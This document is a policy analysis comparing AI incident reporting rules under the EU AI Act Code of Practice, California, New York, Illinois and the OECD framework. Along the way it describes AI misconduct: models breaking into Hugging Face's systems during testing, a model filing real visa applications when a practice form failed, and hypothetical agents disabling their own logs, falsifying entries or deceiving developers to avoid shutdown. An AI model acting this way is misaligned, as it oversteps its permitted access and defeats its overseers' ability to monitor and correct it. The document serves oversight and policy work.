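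### What the form leaves out

One incident can produce an initial report, several intermediate reports and a final report. The law firm network act legal remarked that, given these stages, one would expect the template to have a clear field for the report's status, which implies that it has none. Without that field, an official can usually still tell a first report from a last one by reading it, but the AI Office would find it harder to list overdue reports automatically or to avoid counting the same incident more than once. The Commission had solved this problem six weeks earlier in the high-risk template, which has a set of boxes for the type of report.

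Commitment 9 also has no item for the date the provider became aware that its model was involved, even though every deadline for the initial report runs from that date. The incident's start and end dates don't show this, because a provider may learn of an incident months after it ended. A provider that wants to show it reported on time should add the date itself, for example in the chain of events.

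Other items without their own fields include the countries affected, the number of people harmed and any reports to other authorities. A provider can include them when it describes the harm or its response, and a conscientious one probably will. But the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for this kind of information in November 2026.

The Code lets a provider include several similar incidents in the reports on the first one, if they occur within the reporting period and the provider meets the deadlines for the first. This saves work when one fault causes many similar failures. However, the AI Office cannot tell how many incidents occurred by counting reports, and none of the nine items is the number of incidents a report covers.

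### Deadlines and records

The time limit for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

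The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73, but the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches is new. The Code does not include Article 73's two-day limit for widespread infringements. If a model discriminated against people in five countries, its developer would have 15 days to report it, while the maker of a high-risk system built on the model might have only two.

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its *model's involvement* in the incident. Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 February that a patient died after following a chatbot's medical advice, and on 20 February a developer finds out that the chatbot ran on its model. The initial report is due by 2 March, ten days after the developer found out. The limits also apply if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. The Code allows later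 reports "in exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it a reason not to look too closely for incidents. Measure 9.1 of the Code counters this by committing signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories also commit to making it easier for users, customers and other third parties to report incidents to them or directly to the authorities. According to act legal, the Commission wants providers to start collecting information before an incident occurs, because the early signs are often scattered and easily overwritten.

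While an incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. For example, if a provider discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen its model, it must send the initial report by 6 March. If it sends that report on 6 March, intermediate reports are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

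In the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. This leaves much to the provider's judgement. For example, nobody can recall stolen weights from the internet, so the provider would have to decide when it had done enough about the consequences. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, but having to report to the AI Office every four weeks gives the provider an incentive not to leave a case open.

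Providers must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If an incident happened in 2026 and the provider wrote its root cause analysis in 2027, it must keep the analysis until at least 2032.

### A definition written for systems

Article 55 requires providers of these models to report "serious incidents", but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, not a model. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover the events that Article 55 requires providers to report.

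The Commission fills this gap in paragraph 103 of its guidelines. The AI Office treats an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the harms that Article 3(49) lists for systems. This extends reporting well beyond high-risk uses. For example, if a general chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine and the user dies, the model's provider would have to report the death even if the chatbot is not a high-risk system.

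This part of the Commission's interpretation seems sound. The alternative would make Article 55(1)(c) almost meaningless, and courts usually avoid such readings. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, one of the introductory explanations in the Act, also supports it by referring to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

The Commission's AI Office considers that the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights or associated assets, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the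 model itself, so unauthorised access counts even if nothing is copied.

Including these breaches makes practical sense because the harm from a stolen model may come months later and in another country, when a report can no longer help much. The legal basis is weaker, since theft of weights is not among the harms in Article 3(49) unless it counts as serious harm to property. The European Commission relies on the provider's other duties under Article 55, to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against attack, and reasons that a breach may affect both. But a duty to protect a model does not by itself imply a duty to report its theft. Recital 115 covers model theft in a separate passage on protection, after the sentence on reporting.

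If the Commission fined a company for not reporting a theft, the company could argue that the Commission had stretched a legal term in guidelines it describes as non-binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the point. The argument is weaker for signatories, because they have promised to report such breaches within five days. The uncertainty therefore matters most for companies that have not signed, such as Meta.

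The Code and the guidelines also describe breaches differently, which could matter in practice. The guidelines cover breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which fits an attack on the developer. The Code's deadline applies if the model's involvement led to the breach, which fits an attack that the model carries out or helps with. The Code's wording does not clearly cover the theft of a server containing the weights, because the model plays no part in the theft. The guidelines' wording does not clearly cover a model breaking into a hospital's network, because the developer's own infrastructure may be untouched. The AI Office presumably wants reports of both, and the Code's mention of weight theft suggests that it was meant to cover both too.

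### How serious, and at what stage

The Commission's detailed explanations of "serious" give model providers limited help, because the Commission states that its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the duty under Article 55. The 5% threshold for property damage and the "large scale" condition for rights infringements therefore do not formally apply to models. A model that answers questions for millions of people probably infringes somebody's rights every day, for example by inventing a crime and attributing it to a real person. Without some threshold, a provider that took the wording literally would have to send the AI Office so many reports that they would go unread.

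Some of the events that worry experts most may not be reportable. Signatories to the Code must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list of reportable harms does not match these risks. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group detailed help with a biological weapon, and the police arrest the group before it harms anyone. The developer would have no clear duty to report this under Commitment 9, because nobody has died or fallen ill and the event looks like a near miss. The same is true if a model deceives its developers to avoid being switched off, unless it also gains access to its own weights or causes one of the listed harms.

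An accident during internal testing can count as a reportable incident, because signatories report incidents along a model's entire lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a developer could rely on that exclusion for a model it never intends to release. Some of these models would still be covered, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. That might include a model that writes code for a commercial product, but not one that only runs experiments. Herbosch concludes that the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

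Companies already have to make these judgements. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the AI Act may not have required OpenAI to send. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that in the same month a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

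The AI Office can get information without an incident report. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it has to know enough about an incident to ask about it. It could ask OpenAI about RubyGems because it had heard of the incident, but it might never learn of a theft of model weights that a company kept secret.

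## California's critical safety incident report

California's law has been in force since January 2026, but a company could keep a theft of model weights secret there too. It has to report the theft only if somebody has died or been injured as a result. The law also requires much less information than either of the EU's forms.

### The four items

The incident provisions are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. They require the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, to set up a reporting mechanism that includes:

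1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Suppose a developer is testing a frontier model that controls a laboratory robot. The model does not stop when ordered to, and the robot breaks a technician's wrist. The developer could cover all four items in three or four sentences. The statute would not require it to name the model, explain why the model did not stop or say whether the robot is still running. The list also omits the number of people harmed, the place, any reports to other authorities and the developer's name, though the state presumably asks for the name.

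A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The four required items include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. If a developer reports on 10 June an incident that happened on 1 March, an official can't tell from the required information whether the report is on time or almost three months late. The items also don't include an end date, although some incidents, such as a model evading its monitoring, might last for weeks.

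**Reasons.** The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, so a developer that explains which one applies will usually reveal what kind of harm occurred. The developer must also commit to a legal conclusion, for example that it lost control of its model and that this injured someone. Both EU forms come with an assurance that a report is not an admission of fault. California's Act has no such assurance, which gives lawyers a reason to keep this answer short.

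**Statement.** The report must include a "short and plain statement" of the incident, a phrase also used in the federal rules of civil procedure for the claim that begins a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, the details come out later, when each side has to hand over evidence. The California law doesn't provide for a second stage, so the short statement may be all that the state receives.

California's form has a field for **internal use**, which neither EU form has. The field is useful because developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, when nobody outside the company can observe a failure. The Act doesn't define "internal use". A developer's own safety test probably counts, but it is less clear whether a test run by an outside evaluator on the evaluator's computers does.

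### The state's online portal

The four items are a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to submit their regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Cal OES doesn't list the portal's fields on the page and does not seem to have published them elsewhere, whereas the European Commission published both of its templates.

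A developer preparing for its first incident can therefore plan only around the statute. It might also dispute how far it must answer questions that go beyond the statute, because the Act expressly lets Cal OES make regulations only to accept federal reporting rules as equivalent.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined four types of critical safety incident.

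| Type of incident | Condition | Example that a developer probably need not report |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury results | Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The event fits the definition of catastrophic risk | A chatbot gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine and the user dies |
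| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | An escaped model deletes several companies' records, at a cost of $10 million |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model lies in a test of whether it will lie |

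A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- providing expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
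- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Legislature excluded risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, from lawful activities of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count as damage.

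Some very large disasters would fall outside this definition. For example, a criminal gang might use a frontier model to write malicious code, then direct an attack that shuts down a hospital network and kills 60 patients. The model would have acted under human direction, and it would not have helped with any of the listed kinds of weapon or evaded anyone's control. California would probably not require the developer to report the deaths, though the EU would.

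The definition is also unclear about a risk that materialises only in part. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist, whose attack injures 20 people. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the definition requires more than 50 victims. The state could reply that there was a risk of a much larger attack and that the 20 injuries resulted from it. The state's reading suits a law meant to give early warning, but the developer's is at least as close to the wording. Until a court or the Legislature settles the question, a company has a reasonable argument for not reporting such an attack.

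### Why the injury condition matters

For stolen weights and loss of control, the bodily injury does not have to be serious. The technician's broken wrist is enough if ignoring an order to stop amounts to a loss of control, a term the Act doesn't define. But no other kind of harm meets the condition, so if an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of data and injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described in the fourth type of incident.

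The condition can delay a report for months. Suppose a developer discovers on 3 March that thieves have copied a model's weights. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it must report the theft to the AI Office by 8 March, but California does not yet require a report. In October, a gang uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the connection on 20 October, so its California report is due by 4 November, eight months after it discovered the theft. A warning in March could have helped other developers look for the same intruders.

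The condition has already affected whether an incident had to be reported. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, covered a hearing on 10 August 2026 about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said there that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The details became public because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators released them.

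The state may still learn of a theft from a whistleblower. The Act's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight theft that damages property and covers foundation models of any size. This definition helps determine which employees the provisions protect, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report. The protected employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

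A large developer can also commit itself to more than the law requires. It must publish a safety framework covering how it secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents, and it faces a penalty if it violates that framework. If it promised in the framework to tell Cal OES about every theft of weights, the Attorney General could probably enforce the promise.

### Deception without harm

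Only the fourth type of incident requires no harm, and it covers some events that the EU form for general-purpose models probably misses. For example, an AI agent doing routine programming for its developer might turn off the logging of its own actions and write false entries to hide the gap. Because nobody has been hurt, a signatory to the EU Code would have no clear duty to report this, but the developer might have to report it in California.

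Deception counts only if the model deceives the developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The exception for tests covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", so it should not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills.

The hardest condition to judge is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Legislature did not specify what the risk should be compared with. One developer might reason that a model capable of falsifying its logs is more dangerous than the company had assumed. Another might reason that the risk is no higher than before, because it already expected such behaviour and its other safeguards held. The second developer would not file a report, so Cal OES could not check its reasoning, which makes the provision weakest where a company has become used to deceptive models.

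### Deadlines, updates and penalties

The 15-day limit applies whatever the harm. It starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, and for most types of incident, discovery can't come before the harm occurs.

If a critical safety incident puts somebody in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured, the developer has only 24 hours after discovering the danger to disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The authority doesn't have to be Cal OES, and the Act doesn't specify what the disclosure must contain, so a telephone call may be enough. A careful company would still send Cal OES a report within 15 days, because the Act doesn't clearly excuse it from doing so.

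The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four types require that harm has already occurred. If a developer learned that thieves planned to use its stolen weights in an attack the next day, the literal wording would not require it to warn anyone until someone was hurt. Most companies would call the police anyway, but a rule about imminent danger should apply before anyone is hurt.

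A developer that learns more after its initial report may file an amended one but doesn't have to, so a company that finds the cause two months later can withhold it. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That should discourage a developer from inventing a harmless explanation, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to correct an early guess that turned out to be wrong.

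The duty to report incidents also covers companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but the civil penalty does not. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation, described the law as targeting only companies with that much revenue. A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the penalty.

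Incidents in work for the federal government may also go unreported. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and such a contract might forbid the developer from disclosing an incident.

### Reports from the public and about smaller models

Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism as developers, which is valuable because a victim may notice an incident before the developer does. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

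However, the four items suit developers better than victims. A company under attack may not know that an AI model is responsible, let alone whether the model's developer was using it internally. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers but need not review those from the public.

The Act encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold. Read literally, this makes no sense, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models. The intention is clear enough, and the mistake probably does no harm because these reports are voluntary. The Act does not encourage companies that have only smaller models to report, but they could presumably do so as members of the public.

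### Confidentiality and the annual report

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters noted that even the copies given to legislators and the governor may be redacted. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Act does not address whether an injured person could obtain the report in a lawsuit, so a developer can't assume that what it writes will stay confidential.

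From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the portal collects only the four statutory items, the report can give the number of incidents, when they happened, which part of the definition they met and how many involved internal use, but it could not reliably compare causes or remedies.

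Having so few developers and incidents will make it harder to keep the report anonymous. Only a few companies train models of this size, and the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of what goes wrong with them. If Cal OES had reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any detail might identify the developer, so it would have to leave out nearly everything or publish a report that didn't protect the developer's anonymity.

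### The law's first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement the law. The study describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks, so that policymakers act neither too early nor too late. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some means of checking them, including incident reports.

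The study calls the law a critical first step that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In the same year, however, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study says work remains, including making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one to Cal OES, another to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. Even so, the Hugging Face case supports their point about incident information. It was one of the year's best-known failures of control, but the law, which was meant to produce evidence, did not require a report on it.

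Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also count how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The four statutory items are a poor basis for triage, because an official would have to read every description to sort reports by the number of people hurt or to find those in which the danger was continuing.

The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the governor separately asked for recommendations on adding loss-of-control incidents. Any change to either definition would need new legislation.

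## New York's report and the Illinois law

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports of critical safety incidents, using California's definition. Like California's law, theirs will therefore not require a report of a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. They differ from California's mainly in how soon a report is due and, in New York, in how much more the state may ask for.

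### The 72-hour limit

New York's report has the same four items as California's. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to send it, compared with 15 days in California.

The 72 hours start either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A company chooses when to make a determination, perhaps after weeks of legal review, whereas a reasonable belief depends on the facts it already has. California's limit starts at discovery, and its law doesn't specify how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before it counts as discovered.

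Suppose an AI agent in a hospital keeps changing the settings of infusion pumps after staff have ordered it to stop, and a patient dies. On 1 March 2027, the developer finds logs that show both the order and the changes. On 8 March, its lawyers conclude that this was a loss of control. The New York report would be due on 4 March if the deadline is counted from the discovery of the logs, or on 11 March if it is counted from the lawyers' conclusion. The California report would be due on 16 or 23 March, depending on which event counts as discovering the incident.

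Section 1422 joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't state which one controls. A developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, but that reading would let it delay its determination indefinitely and leave the reasonable-belief test with no effect. A court would more likely apply whichever deadline came first, so a careful company would count from when its logs first gave it grounds for a reasonable belief. The word "determination" probably comes from the Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation, which in 2017 gave banks and insurers 72 hours from a determination that a cybersecurity event had occurred.

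The shorter limit will do little for early warning as long as most types of incident are reportable only once they cause an injury. In the earlier example, where a gang used stolen weights in a deadly attack on a hospital months after the theft, the developer's report would be due in New York on 23 October, only 12 days before it would be due in California.

New York, like California, doesn't require a developer to update its report. The short deadline also makes this more important, because the state may receive only the first version, written when the developer knew least about the incident.

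New York also kept California's 24-hour rule for incidents that put someone in imminent danger. Section 1422 makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" this rule, so a developer might think a call to the police replaces the report. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* concludes that the developer must do both. That reading is safer, since the police may have no reason to pass the information on.

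### The new office and its power to add fields

Reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on its staffing in September. On 10 November DIGIT opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A week later the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

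DIGIT does not appear to have published a proposed rule or a draft incident form. New rules normally go through public comment, so the first reports will probably contain the four statutory items and answers to any further questions on the portal.

DIGIT has more power to expand the form than its Californian counterpart. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* contrasts DIGIT's authority to adopt rules "as needed" with California's law, which gives the responsible agency no broad rulemaking power. According to Wiley Rein, New York's rules may impose "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for "post-critical safety incident information". That authority should let DIGIT ask which model was involved and how many people it hurt, and require a second report once the developer has found the cause.

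Such a rule could partly close a gap that *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies in the state laws, which require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Having to report the cause would give a company a strong reason to investigate. DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements may not let it order a company to preserve its logs, although its general power to make rules might.

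DIGIT might also try to require reports of events outside the definition, such as thefts of model weights that have hurt nobody, under another name. The phrase "additional reporting requirements" is broad enough to support this. A developer would probably answer that the legislature chose the injury condition deliberately and that an office can't remove it by rule. The outcome is hard to predict, but this is the only way to get earlier warnings in any of the three states without a new law.

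The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This gives a company writing a report some reassurance, but less than the EU forms' statement that filing a report is not an admission of fault.

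### Who else may see a report

California lets its authorities share incident reports only with certain state and federal bodies, while New York lets DIGIT send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase isn't limited to New York or even to the United States, so DIGIT could probably send a report to California or to the EU's AI Office. DIGIT may consider trade secrets and security but, unlike California's authorities, doesn't have to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

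Sharing reports with other states could compromise their confidentiality. Section 1422 exempts incident reports from New York's public records law, including reports that DIGIT has passed on, but New York can't change other states' records laws. If DIGIT sent a report to a state without a similar exemption, a journalist there might be able to obtain it. DIGIT could ask for a confidentiality agreement first, but its enforceability would depend on the receiving state's law.

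DIGIT's annual reports begin in January 2028, a year after California's. They go to the governor and the leaders of the legislature's technology committees, and DIGIT can use them to recommend changes to the Act. It could ask for a wider definition, for example, if the present one brings in almost no incidents.

### What the 2025 bill would have captured

New York's legislature first passed a much broader bill, in June 2025. It would have applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and required them to put in place "appropriate" safeguards against disasters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the bill would also have barred the release of models that pose certain risks.

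Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the agreed change, called a chapter amendment in New York, on 6 January 2026. The second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

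The amendment replaced the bill's "safety incident" with California's critical safety incident. Under the June text, a company would have had to report any known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. It would also have had to report four kinds of event if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased *risk* of such harm:

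- a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model

None of these four required anyone to have been hurt.

| Event | June 2025 bill | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights of a highly capable model and nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
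| A model leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems, without injuring anyone | Probably reportable | Reportable only if the model also deceives its developer in the way the law describes |
| The safeguards against requests for help with weapons fail for a week | Probably reportable | Not reportable unless a listed harm follows |
| A robot ignores an order to stop and breaks a technician's wrist | Probably not, because it is little evidence of a risk to 100 people | Reportable if this is a loss of control |

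Hochul had a point about specificity. Companies could easily have disagreed about whether a theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk, while an injury is much easier to establish. But most of the gain in clarity came from not requiring a report of a theft until somebody is hurt, and the amended law's provision on deception kept an equally vague phrase, "materially increased catastrophic risk".

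The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have met the June definition, since no user had asked them to do it and the intrusion showed what they could do without direction. Under the amended law, New York would presumably conclude, as California officials did, that the incident fell below the threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, affected companies and government evaluators. On this evidence, the June definition was more useful than the one that replaced it.

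### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four types of critical safety incident and the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. A developer must report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois left out New York's alternative trigger, a determination that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't argue that the 72 hours start only once its lawyers have made that determination.

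The Illinois law is inconsistent about what a report must contain. The state must set up a reporting mechanism with the same four items as California's, but the paragraph on the developer's duty lists only three and omits internal use. New York's June 2025 bill listed the same three, so the omission may be left over from text that Illinois borrowed. If the state's form has a question about internal use, most companies will answer it, but a company that left it blank could cite the statute.

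The duty to report incidents starts on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the Act, because the section on incidents has no start date of its own. Large developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists both duties in one sentence that opens with the 2028 date, which could suggest that the later date also applies to incident reports.

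Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, also from 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, not the separate section that requires incident reporting. A framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor may well come across one that the developer never reported. But the Act doesn't require auditors to look for unreported incidents. That is a missed opportunity, because the state has few other ways of finding them.

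Like California, Illinois exempts incident reports from public records requests. It also tries to exempt reports made by employees, but the clause refers to Section 30 of the Act, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error. Until one does, an employee who reports a concealed incident can't be sure that the exemption covers the report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
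|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Enacted, not yet applicable; starts 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet applicable; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Time limit | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Items in the statute | Four | Four | Three for the developer, four for the state's mechanism |
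| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Dunne (2026) sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois audits. The laws' shared definitions support this view, but their incident reporting rules are only partly coordinated. A developer would have to report the same event to four offices under three different timing rules, and none of the states accepts a report made to another.

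The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also examines the three laws together. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with AI. This is a good argument for letting developers write their own safety frameworks, but a weaker one for keeping incident reports so short, because an authority will want to know which model failed and how many people it hurt however the technology changes.

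### Federal preemption

Federal law has not overridden, or preempted, any of these state duties so far. President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in spring 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

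Congress had stalled on federal AI rules by June, when *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) surveyed the states' progress. The proposed Great American AI Act would not override several state measures, including the Illinois law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) still called for a federal statute to replace the states' rules. Developers should therefore prepare to report in New York and Illinois from January.

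The White House has begun to build its own reporting process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a 2026 test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A White House task force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this.

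California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report on the visa applications, because nobody was hurt and the model does not seem to have deceived its developer. The White House statement does not make injury a condition for reporting, so a federal process that followed it could cover many incidents that the state laws do not. But that process would need a legal basis to bind companies, and the incident practices that three federal agencies published in October are voluntary.

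## The OECD's 29 reporting criteria

The OECD framework has 29 criteria, or fields, but nobody has a duty to fill them in, whereas California's law requires reports with four items. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, February 2025) presents the framework as a common base for national schemes, whether voluntary or mandatory. The framework has no deadline and no authority to receive reports. A country that adopted it would decide who must report, when and to whom, and could make more of the criteria mandatory.

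The OECD wanted countries to agree on the fields before they built their own schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly. But the EU had already adopted the AI Act the year before the OECD published its criteria, and California, New York and Illinois have since written their own lists.

### Where the criteria came from

Perset and colleagues started from four existing resources:

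- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, with 37 criteria on matters such as a system's task, data and economic context
- the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, which uses two classification schemes with 88 criteria between them
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, which has 16 criteria and covers 47 jurisdictions
- the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor, with 27 criteria

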